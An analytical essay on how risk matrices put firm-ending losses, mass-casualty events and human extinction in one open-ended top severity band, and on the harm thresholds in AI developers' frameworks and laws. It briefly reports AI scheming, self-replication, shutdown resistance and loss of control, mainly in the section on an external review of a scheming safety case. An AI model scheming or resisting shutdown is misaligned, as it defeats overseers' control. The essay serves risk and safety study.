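# Severity scales that put mass-casualty and extinction outcomes in one category

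## How severity scales work and where their top band begins

A risk matrix is a grid used to set a priority for each risk from its likelihood band and its severity band. Companies, armed forces and governments use these grids to decide which dangers to deal with first. The severity scale usually ends in a category called something like "catastrophic", which has a lower limit but no upper one. A loss that bankrupts the company, an attack that kills thousands of people and the end of humanity can all get the same severity rating, although they differ by many orders of magnitude. This hardly matters for most firms, because nothing they do could kill millions of people, but it does matter for developers of artificial intelligence, whose work could lead to anything from a lawsuit to, on some accounts, human extinction.

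Risk matrices are very widely used, and Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, give national risk registers, international safety standards and military risk assessments as examples. They add that many people who fill in or read a matrix do so rarely, sometimes only because a compliance rule requires it.

### From the risk register to the coloured cell

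A company first records each risk it has identified in a risk register, along with the measures against it and the person responsible for them. Assessors then estimate how likely each event is and how bad it would be. *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guide for people who manage the safety of military equipment, lists the usual bases for these estimates: the judgement of experts who know similar systems, historical data, and detailed models such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

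Each estimate then goes into a band, and an axis typically has three to eight bands. Some organisations describe the bands in words ("remote", "frequent"), and others use figures, such as a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at one site.

A likelihood band and a severity band together identify one cell in the matrix. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, uses the most common layout, five bands by five. Likelihood runs from 5 (frequent) down to 1 (extremely improbable) and severity from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible), so a "remote" event with "hazardous" consequences is a 3B. Management colours the cells in advance. Red means the organisation must stop the activity or reduce the risk at once. Yellow means senior managers may accept the risk after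 weighing costs and benefits, and green means the organisation only has to monitor it.

Some matrices use numbers instead of colours. Under International Maritime Organization guidelines, which the Ministry of Defence reproduces, assessors add a frequency index to a severity index. Both indices are roughly logarithmic, so adding them amounts to multiplying likelihood by severity. An older British defence standard sorts the cells into classes A to D, and the class determines which level of management must approve the risk. Ratings therefore affect who is told about a risk as well as how quickly people act on it.

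In a hypothetical example from ICAO, an airline wants to fly aircraft that stood idle for more than six months during the COVID-19 pandemic, while many of the staff who tracked their maintenance were on furlough. A malfunction on the first flight is very likely and could have hazardous consequences, so the risk is rated 4B, a red cell. The airline rehires staff, completes the overdue maintenance and schedules a test flight without passengers. The assessors then rate the risk again, and it moves to yellow or green.

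### Band width and the severity ceiling

A severity band is one step of the scale, and every outcome inside it receives the same rating. Its width is the worst outcome in the band divided by the mildest. If a band runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, then

width = U / L.

The Ministry of Defence gives the example of a severity band that runs from 1 to 10 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. If each likelihood band also spans a factor of ten, then risk (likelihood multiplied by severity) can vary by a factor of 100 within a single cell of the matrix. The ministry concludes that the matrix is useful for distinguishing large differences in risk but not small ones.

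Designers choose coarse bands because risks differ so much in size that equal steps would need too many rows. They instead start each band at a multiple of the previous band's starting value. Sutherland and colleagues report that almost all matrices have non-linear axes. In the UK register they studied, each likelihood band covered probabilities five times greater than those in the band before.

Unlike the other bands, the top band has an L but no U. Its lower limit is also the severity ceiling, the point above which a worse outcome no longer raises the rating. The band's width therefore depends on the worst possible outcome, whatever the designer intended. If the band begins at one death and the worst case is the death of all eight billion people alive, its width is 8,000,000,000. If it begins at 1,000 deaths, its width is still 8,000,000. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold removes three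 orders of magnitude from the width and leaves almost seven.

### Four published top bands

The threshold for the top band varies a good deal between scales. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E) starts its top band at a single death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of ten million dollars. ICAO starts its own at "multiple deaths" or the destruction of an aircraft or other equipment.

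Companies that rate every risk, from fraud to fire, on one scale tend to measure severity against their own finances. ICAO prints one such scale in an annex as a model for organisations designing their own. It has separate rows for people, information, property, budget, reputation and capability. A single death falls in the fourth of five bands. The fifth begins at multiple deaths, a cost above 30 percent of the annual budget, or a failure that threatens the organisation's survival.

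The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) applies the same method to a whole country. It is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the United Kingdom. According to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, a "catastrophic" impact in the 2023 edition meant more than 1,000 deaths and damage in the tens of billions of pounds.

| Scale | Where the top band begins | Upper limit |
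|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E, Department of Defense | One death or permanent total disability; irreversible significant environmental damage; a loss of $10 million | None |
| Aviation severity table, ICAO | Multiple deaths; aircraft or equipment destroyed | None |
| Enterprise scale in the annex, ICAO | Multiple deaths; more than 30% of annual budget; more than 50% of assets; survival threatened | None, except that nobody can lose more than 100% of their assets |
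| UK register, 2023 edition, as reported by ITPro | More than 1,000 deaths; tens of billions of pounds | None |

The lower bands have upper limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 register means up to 200 deaths and up to 400 casualties. If "catastrophic" still begins at 1,000 deaths, the "significant" band runs from 200 to 1,000 deaths, a fivefold range. The "catastrophic" band is much wider. An older edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2*, puts the toll of pandemic influenza at 20,000 to 750,000 additional deaths, and the upper figure is 750 times the "catastrophic" threshold.

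Aviation has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. ICAO's second-highest band, "hazardous", includes serious injury, and the top band begins at multiple deaths, so the table doesn't mention a single death. *What's in a number?* (2018), a guest post by HarbottleHughes for Wolters Kluwer, observes that assessors would have to class one or two deaths with the total loss of an aircraft and mass casualties. This follows from the wording for two deaths but is an interpretation for one.

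A jet blast that kills two ground workers (the agency counts such deaths) and the crash of an airliner with 400 people on board are both rated A. If assessors also think them equally likely, both go in the same cell of the matrix and get the same colour, although the crash could kill 200 times as many people. The British aviation regulator has reduced the problem by adding the death of "a number of people" to its "hazardous" band, so its top band starts at a higher death toll but still has no upper limit. ICAO concedes that a matrix can give the same level to very different risks (range compression) and can rate the smaller of two risks higher (rank reversal).

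BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) singles out a pandemic and a failure of the water infrastructure as the most severe risks in the UK's 2026 National Risk Register. The two share a cell because, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), both have a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. Officials rate each risk on seven dimensions, from human welfare to international order, and the most severe consequences drive the score, so an equal score does not mean that they expect equal numbers of deaths. The water risk rose to the top band after new analysis of the effect on essential services. A reader who sees only the cell cannot tell which dimension put a risk there, or how far it exceeds the band's lower limit.

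Officials also leave highly unlikely extremes off the chart. For each risk, they rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version. They use a separate analysis and a different method for slow-moving dangers, which the UK Government says include the evolving impact of artificial intelligence.

### A ladder of outcomes

To see what a top band contains, one needs names for the outcomes inside it. Five are enough here. The sizes are rough.

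| Outcome | Meaning | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-ending loss | A loss that exceeds what the company can pay and so ends it | From about a million dollars for a small firm to hundreds of billions for the largest; possibly no deaths |
| Mass-casualty outcome | An event that kills from dozens to millions of people and from which the world recovers | 10 to 1,000,000 deaths and somewhat above |
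| Global catastrophe | Harm on the scale of the whole world | 10 million to billions of deaths |
| Extinction | The death of all, or practically all, human beings | About 8 billion deaths |
| Irreversible harm without extinction | Harm from which the people or the society affected cannot recover, although people survive | No fixed death toll: anything from none to billions |

The line between a mass-casualty outcome and a global catastrophe is the least settled. The essay *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* collects several definitions. The best known comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They consider an event with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, too small to count. An event with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage,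 such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if it spares some region of the world. They deliberately leave the threshold vague between these two levels, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

Others draw the line at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today, which is eighty times the toll that Bostrom and Ćirković count as sufficient. Yassif's definition, which the same essay cites, has no number and requires that the event could permanently damage civilisation's long-term potential or threaten its survival. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would meet Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but not the one-tenth threshold, and it would not meet Yassif's definition if the world recovered. Two assessors who both write "global catastrophe" in a risk register may therefore mean events whose death tolls differ eightyfold, or events of different kinds.

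Irreversible harm without extinction fits badly on a scale based on death tolls, because deaths don't measure how severe it is. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* gives three ways this could happen, which are extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. A collapse would probably kill a great many people, but a dystopia might not, because a totalitarian government could take over the world with little bloodshed. Ord also describes dystopias that most people alive at the time would want, such as a world that forever fails to recognise some serious injustice.

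Whether a bloodless dystopia counts as a catastrophe depends on the assessor's moral theory. On a scale that counts only deaths, it would get the lowest rating, or none. A top band with no upper limit therefore includes extinction but may exclude this kind of dystopia.

The top band of MIL-STD-882E begins at one death, below any mass-casualty outcome. The enterprise scale's top band begins roughly where the company's survival is in doubt. The UK register's top band begins highest, at 1,000 deaths, which is still in the lower half of the mass-casualty range. None of the four scales distinguishes a disaster that kills a few thousand people from a global catastrophe, or either of these from extinction.

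### The accidents for which engineers built these scales

Leaving the top band without an upper limit did little harm in the settings where the scales were developed. The Ministry of Defence says the matrix applies strictly to accidents, and its examples come from military equipment, ships and offshore oil and gas installations. The Department of Defense similarly says in the foreword to its standard that the purpose is to protect personnel from accidental death, injury and illness, and equipment and property from accidental destruction. Such accidents have physical limits. A ship carries a certain number of people, and an explosion at a plant reaches a certain distance, so a scale's designer could write "multiple deaths" without giving an upper figure. Company-wide scales had a similar limit, because a company's owners had no reason to grade losses beyond its ruin.

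The Ministry of Defence says each axis of a matrix has to span the full range of outcomes that people consider possible "for the system of interest". For a ferry with 2,000 people on board, a top band that begins at ten deaths covers a 200-fold range, which is crude but perhaps bearable. If the system could harm people anywhere in the world, the same top band covers most of the range. The ministry also warns that ratings of different systems on a common matrix may not be comparable, and that nobody should use a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

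Organisations often ignore such conditions. ICAO says aviation inspectors commonly find severity definitions that one organisation has copied from another without regard to context, often because the same consultant sold both a standard matrix. In this way, a scale made for the loss of an aircraft or a plant can reach a company with a very different worst case. AI developers have partly avoided this by writing their own thresholds for severe harm, but those thresholds are also lower limits.

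## How an open-ended top band changes the ranking of risks

In the best-known critique of risk matrices, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described both faults that ICAO concedes, range compression and rank reversal. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent.

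### Why a grid misorders risks

Neither fault requires an open-ended top band. Both arise because risk, the product of probability and severity, does not change along the lines of a grid. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that works through Cox's proofs, explains the geometry. If severity runs along the horizontal axis and probability up the vertical one, all the points with the same risk n lie on the curve

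probability = n / severity,

which slopes down from left to right. Cell boundaries are horizontal or vertical, so they cannot follow it. Where a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge cuts both cells. Part of the green cell then lies above the curve and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. A yellow cell between them prevents this particular error, but the same thing happens at the edges of the yellow cell.

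Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an older version of the US military standard. One source spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the ten-pound spill has marginal or critical severity and is rated a high risk. Over a week, however, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times the large one.

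Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" if severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his reasoning. He took a two-by-two matrix and assumed that frequency equals a constant z minus severity. The matrix rates a risk low if both values are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Suppose that z is 0.75 and each axis splits at 0.5. A risk with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, and its size (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A risk with severity and frequency of 0.375 each is rated low, although its size is 0.14. In this setup no medium risk is larger than any low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does.

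Vatanpour and colleagues then tested the idea on twelve infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The matrix clearly compressed the range, giving the same low rating to risks that differed in size by a factor of a thousand. Rank reversal appeared only when the researchers added points generated from a fitted curve. Two of these points were rated medium although they were smaller than a real virus risk rated low. The researchers concluded that the practical scope of the problem was limited and that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

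This is fair evidence against the strongest reading of Cox, but it has little bearing on an open-ended top band. The researchers gave every infection in the highest severity category the same value, 100,000, so their data could not show any variation within that category.

Cox also argued that nobody can objectively categorise the severity of an event whose consequences are uncertain, and that different users may give opposite ratings to the same risk. Suppose that a failure would kill 100 people in 99 cases out of 100 and a million people in the remaining case. The most likely toll is 100, the average is about 10,000 and the worst is a million. If "catastrophic" begins at 1,000 deaths, an assessor who uses the most likely toll puts the failure below the top band. Assessors who use the average or the worst case both put it in the top band, so the rating does not reflect the roughly hundredfold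 difference between those two tolls.

Julian Talbot, a practitioner, objects in a reply to Cox that the only consequence table in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define consequences. Better definitions would settle some disputes about which band an event belongs in, but they would not help to rank events that everyone already agrees are catastrophic.

### Ranking by likelihood alone

Krisper gives the example of a scale for oil leaks with four severity bands, the highest of which covers anything above 10 litres. A car that leaks half a litre a week scores 6 and an aircraft that leaks 100 litres every half-year scores 4, even though the aircraft loses 200 litres a year and the car loses 26. (Krisper mistakenly puts the car's yearly loss at about 100 litres.) An aircraft that leaked 10,000 litres every half-year would also score 4.

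If two risks are both in the top severity band, their ranking depends only on likelihood. On a five-by-five matrix that multiplies the severity and likelihood band numbers, each risk scores five times its likelihood band number. Adding the band numbers would produce the same order.

Let p be the yearly probability of each event and s the number of deaths, and let risk 2 be the one with the worse outcome, so that s2 is greater than s1. Risk 2 is the larger risk if

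p2 × s2 > p1 × s1, or equivalently p1/p2 < s2/s1.

The matrix nevertheless puts risk 1 first if risk 1 is in a higher likelihood band, which requires p1 to be greater than p2. For two risks in different likelihood bands, the order is therefore wrong whenever

1 < p1/p2 < s2/s1.

Two risks in the top severity band tie if they share a likelihood band, however different their death tolls. If their likelihood bands differ, the matrix ranks the more likely risk higher, even when the other has more expected deaths. In an ordinary severity band that spans a factor of ten, one risk can be at most ten times as severe as another, so this error can occur only when their probabilities are fairly close. In the top band, the ratio between death tolls is limited only by the number of people in the world, so the error can occur even when the probabilities are far apart.

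### A lawsuit, an attack and a loss of control

In this invented example, an AI developer uses a five-by-five matrix with annual likelihood bands of below 0.1 percent (1), 0.1 to 1 percent (2), 1 to 10 percent (3), 10 to 50 percent (4) and above 50 percent (5). Three risks fall in the top severity band. Risk A is a $20 billion court judgment that ends the firm. Risk B is an attack, aided by the firm's AI, that kills 10,000 people. Risk C is a loss of control over an AI system that kills everyone, about 8.2 billion people.

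| Risk | Probability a year | Score | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss a year at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: firm-ending judgment | 5% | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0 | $1 billion |
| B: AI-assisted attack | 0.5% | 2 × 5 = 10 | 50 | $500 million |
| C: loss of control | 0.01% | 1 × 5 = 5 | 820,000 | $8.2 trillion |

Ranking the risks by expected deaths exactly reverses the matrix's order. B is 50 times as likely as C, but C would kill 820,000 times as many people. B becomes the larger risk only if the annual probability of C falls below B's 50 expected deaths a year divided by 8.2 billion, or about 6 in a billion. That is about 1/16,000 of the figure in the table, so even a very large error in the estimate for C would not make the matrix's order correct.

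Going by the scores, A would also be three times as serious as C. But band numbers show only order, so they can't support that ratio, and in the case of A and C even the order is wrong. Wolters Kluwer makes the same complaint about ratios in the British aviation regulator's guidance, where the numbers would make a remote, hazardous event twice as risky as an improbable, major one.

Measuring all three risks in money changes part of the result. At $10 million a life, A moves above B, as in the matrix, and C stays first. B moves back above A if a life is worth more than $20 million, so whether the matrix misorders them depends on a value judgement. No plausible value changes whether the matrix ranks C correctly, because C stays ahead of A unless a life is worth less than about $1,220. If anything, the comparison overstates A, because it counts the whole legal judgment as a loss even though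 the claimants receive the money.

The example treats the probabilities as known, though there are serious doubts that anyone can estimate one like C's. It also gives each death equal weight, which leaves out any reason to think extinction is worse than its death toll, such as the loss of all future generations. Including such reasons would put C further ahead.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an AI system is safe, describes the extreme case of such weighting. If a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity "would appear to be infinite" in a conventional safety assessment. C would then rank first at any probability above zero, but the developer could not compare two extinction risks with each other, since both would be infinite. If the death toll were counted as a finite number, a 0.01 percent chance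 of extinction would be ten times as bad as a 0.001 percent chance.

Cox warned that the categories of a matrix cannot guide spending on countermeasures, and the three risks show why. Suppose the developer can afford to halve one of them, and each costs the same to halve. If the developer followed the scores, it would halve A, which would prevent no deaths. Halving B would prevent 25 expected deaths a year, and halving C would prevent 410,000.

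The same problem recurs when assessors rate the risks again. If better emergency planning cut the toll of the attack (B) from 10,000 to 1,500, it would save 85 percent of the victims, but B would still score 10. If better security made C ten times less likely, it would prevent 738,000 expected deaths a year, but C would still score 5 because the lowest likelihood band extends down to zero. A team that has to show progress on the matrix therefore has more reason to work on the lawsuit than on B or C.

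### The width of the top band

The wider the top band, the further apart two risks can be and still be ranked in the wrong order. Raising the band's lower limit makes it narrower. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, advises designers to define both ends of the severity range. In the table, the upper end is extinction.

| Where the top band begins | Width | How many likelihood bands apart two misordered risks can be |
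|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 8,200,000 | 7 |
| 1 million deaths | 8,200 | 4 |
| 500 million deaths | About 16 | 2 |

The last column assumes that each likelihood band spans a factor of ten, as in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which presents a method for assessing the dangers of AI systems. Risks in neighbouring bands may have almost the same probability, but the probabilities of risks two bands apart differ by more than a factor of ten, and those of risks three bands apart by more than a factor of a hundred. The order can be wrong only while this minimum factor is smaller than the width. With a top band that starts at 1,000 deaths, a risk can therefore be seven likelihood bands below another and still be the larger of the two.

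BCS, the British professional body for computing, says tenfold bands are the most common kind in financial scales but are too coarse for safety, since losses of $12,000 and $95,000 fall in the same band. A top band that runs from 1,000 deaths to human extinction, or about 8.2 billion deaths, covers an 8.2-million-fold range.

The difficulty is greatest in the cell for the highest severity and lowest likelihood, which holds C. Primatech points out that this cell covers the widest range of possible risks and that its risks are the most uncertain. It also has no satisfactory colour. Cox's minimum requirement for a matrix, as Eight to Late explains it, is that every red risk should be larger than every green one. If the top severity band begins at 1,000 deaths and the lowest likelihood band ends at 0.1 percent a year, the cell's risks range from almost zero to 8.2 million expected deaths a year.

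A green rating would therefore rank C below a red risk with 600 expected deaths, an event that kills 1,000 people and has a 60 percent chance of happening each year. A red rating would be wrong for an event that kills 1,000 people but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. That leaves yellow, which meets Cox's requirement, but managers then can't tell C from the one-in-a-trillion event.

### Average scores in a survey of AI risks

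In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a risk matrix as one way to express a systemic risk, for example as "unlikely" probability and "high" impact. Citing Cox among others, they warn that scores can give a false sense of precision, particularly in comparisons across domains.

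*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. For risks in their own field, the experts divided 100 percent probability among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm.

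MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, turns each set of answers into an average on a scale from 1 to 5. In its example, a risk with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and larger chances of milder harm averages 2.55. The catastrophe scores 5 whether it kills a million people or everyone, so the average is the same in both cases, although the expected deaths from it would be 50,000 in the first and 410 million in the second.

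The averages also hide differences in the likelihood of catastrophe. The five most severe risks in the survey have mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 under business as usual. Yet the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 12.8 percent for false information and 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities such as weapons design that could cause mass harm. A risk with a lower chance of catastrophe can have a similar mean if it has a higher chance of moderate or severe harm.

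Saeri and colleagues publish the chance of catastrophe separately, which is more informative than the mean. But ranking risks by that chance ignores differences in severity within the top band. In a scenario where governments and companies take pragmatic measures, the experts gave environmental harm a 12 percent chance of catastrophe and AI misalignment (systems that pursue goals people did not intend) 9 percent. By the inequality above, misalignment should rank higher if its average catastrophe would be more than a third worse than the average environmental one. The severity levels do not show whether this is so, because they do not distinguish between outcomes above the catastrophic threshold.

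Outcomes also enter the top level at different degrees of harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The two numerical thresholds, one million deaths and $100 billion in losses, are also far apart. Treating them as equal implies a value of $100,000 per life. At $10 million per life, a $100 billion loss equals 10,000 deaths, so a financial disaster can count as catastrophic at a hundredth of the harm required for a deadly one.

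### The same fault in rules for accepting risk

A rule for accepting risk can set one limit for a whole severity band. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator sets an acceptable frequency for catastrophic accidents. One figure works in aviation because the toll of an accident is limited.

Suppose an AI developer adopts a similar rule and accepts any top-band risk with a probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The rule allows 0.1 expected deaths a year from an event that kills 1,000 people, and 820,000 from extinction. The second figure is 8.2 million times the first, which is also the ratio between the largest and smallest death tolls in the band. To hold extinction to the same 0.1 expected deaths, the developer would need to require a probability of no more than 1 in 82 billion a year.

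The safety margin that the European code requires, to allow for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail, does not remove this inconsistency. If the developer made its limit ten times stricter, it would still accept 0.01 expected deaths in one case and 82,000 in the other. JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists inconsistent acceptance of risk among the known deficiencies of risk matrices, along with range compression.

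Saeri and colleagues use a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, and they write that many risk-governance frameworks would call that chance "intolerable". The warning is sound, since 10 percent is far too high for any outcome in their top level. They say that small changes to the severity thresholds could move some risks across the reference level, and they do not propose it as a cutoff for deciding which risks to accept. A cutoff at 10 percent would fail in the same way as the developer's rule, because it would reject an 11 percent chance of a million deaths (110,000 expected deaths) and allow a 9 percent chance of extinction (738 million expected deaths).

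## The case for one top category

A defender of the single top category can accept this arithmetic and still keep the category as a threshold for action. Any risk above the threshold would get the organisation's fullest response, however far above it the risk lies. Grading outcomes within the category would then add work without changing what anyone does. It would also add false precision, because assessors would have to put figures on events that have never happened.

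### When one category is enough

The argument is correct under a simple condition. Suppose that a safeguard costs C a year and lowers the yearly probability of an event by d. If the event would kill s people and preventing a death is worth v, the safeguard is worth its cost whenever

d × s × v > C.

Because the left side grows with s, if the inequality holds at the band's lower limit, it also holds for every worse outcome. The organisation can therefore buy the safeguard without knowing whether the event would kill a thousand people or eight billion.

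A safeguard that costs $10 million a year might cut the yearly chance of an attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If each life is valued at $10 million, the safeguard is worth buying against any attack that would kill more than 200 people. If the top category starts at 1,000 deaths, the safeguard is worth buying against every attack in that category, and a finer severity scale would be wasted effort.

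A low threshold also helps when nobody knows the worst case. The failure described earlier, which would usually kill 100 people but could kill a million, exceeds a threshold of 1,000 deaths on only some estimates but exceeds a threshold of 50 on all of them. Two assessors who disagree about whether a loss of control over AI would kill thousands of people or everyone can still agree that it would kill more than 50, and they can act before they resolve that disagreement.

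However, a low threshold for the top category doesn't fit well with an expensive response. Against an attack that would kill 50 people, the $10 million safeguard prevents a quarter of a death a year, a benefit worth $2.5 million. An organisation with a low threshold must therefore keep its response cheap or overspend on the smaller risks. If it wants an expensive response, it needs a high threshold, and its assessors must again argue about which risks meet it.

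### The thresholds that AI developers chose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. The definition "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk", so one category covers both a financial disaster that kills no one and the end of humanity. OpenAI described the areas it monitored as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and a tripwire detects a crossing without measuring the size of what crossed it.

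OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" roughly as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. OpenAI explains that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This is a good reason for having a threshold, since a team that had to deal with every harm would have less time for biological weapons. But the same reasoning supports sorting risks by size above the threshold, where work on preventing an attack that kills 2,000 people takes attention from preventing extinction.

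Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. The harm must also have a plausible causal path, have been out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either strike at once or be impossible to remedy, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. Extra severity cannot make up for failing another criterion. A danger that could kill a few thousand people would qualify if it met the other criteria, but one that could kill everyone would not if nobody could yet test for it. OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail a criterion in a separate category for research, including a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown.

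OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria. In 2023 it had described a model at the highest level of persuasion as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The blogger thezvi cited that level's definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found the reason for the change unconvincing, although he accepted that part of the response to persuasion risks has to come from society as a whole. His objection has some merit, because a takeover by persuasion could be bloodless, like the dystopias described earlier, and a threshold based only on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses would not cover it.

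Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines "catastrophic risk" without a number. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, uses the term in its plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. These examples suggest a much higher threshold than OpenAI's. An attack that killed 2,000 people would count as severe harm for OpenAI, but it might well not destabilise any global system. Anthropic addresses the numerical definitions in laws separately.

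Google DeepMind has declined to set a numerical threshold for severe harm. In a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, it defined severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Existential catastrophes clearly count, and harms that happen regularly, such as a fatal car crash, do not. DeepMind wrote that society, not the company, should decide about everything in between. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced a revision of its safety framework that September, it again gave no figure, referring to expected harm "at severe scale".

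### A safety case that left harm undefined

DeepMind's position is principled, since a private company has no obvious right to decide how many deaths the public should tolerate. That position caused trouble when outsiders tried to check one of the company's claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the attempt. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

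They objected that the safety case never defined severe harm or explained why it left out lesser harms. In their view, a developer has to state the scale of harm it means until society agrees on a definition, because nobody can review a claim of safety without knowing what the system is supposed to be safe from. They noted that a medical safety case would specify outcomes for patients and an automotive one would use a scale of injuries.

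One step of the argument shows why the missing number matters. DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert. The reviewers answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

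Whether these cases refute DeepMind depends on where severe harm begins. The reviewers present both CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as examples of severe harm, but only CrowdStrike passes their financial threshold of $1 billion. Under OpenAI's 2025 threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, even CrowdStrike would count only if the worldwide loss was at least fifty times the British one. A single top category can work without an upper limit, but it needs a lower one, because otherwise DeepMind and its critics could disagree about the same accident and both be right.

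The reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm, based partly on the scale of the UK's National Protective Security Authority. On that scale, a severe event causes 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds of damage. The reviewers' version, set out in an appendix, also starts above 100 deaths but has no upper limit. This suited their purpose because DeepMind had claimed that its model could not cause severe harm at all, and that claim would be equally false whether the model could cause hundreds of deaths or human extinction.

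### Legal limits and the price of a death

The reviewers also drew on New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models. As amended, it covers any single incident that kills or severely injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) uses similar figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident, and OpenAI applies these figures to both jurisdictions. OpenAI also assesses harmful manipulation, so a risk related to persuasion has returned in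 a document written to satisfy the law. The company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and has not set any levels for it.

OpenAI therefore uses two thresholds at once. OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing the new document that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If "thousands" starts at 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $100 billion, the framework's threshold is 20 times higher than the legal one in deaths and 100 times higher in dollars. An attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under the legal threshold but would fall below severe harm under the framework.

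Each pair of limits also implies an exchange rate between money and lives, which is the financial limit divided by the number of victims.

| Threshold | Victims | Financial loss | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2023, OpenAI | "Many" people killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None, for lack of a number |
| Preparedness Framework, 2025, OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million a victim, with both limits at their lowest |
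| Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million a death |
| RAISE Act, as reported in *Lessons from External Review* | More than 50 killed or severely injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million a victim |
| UK protective security scale, as reported in *Lessons from External Review* | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds | About £10 million a death, with both limits at their lowest |
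| Reviewers' own definition in *Lessons from External Review* | More than 100 killed, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | $10 million a death |
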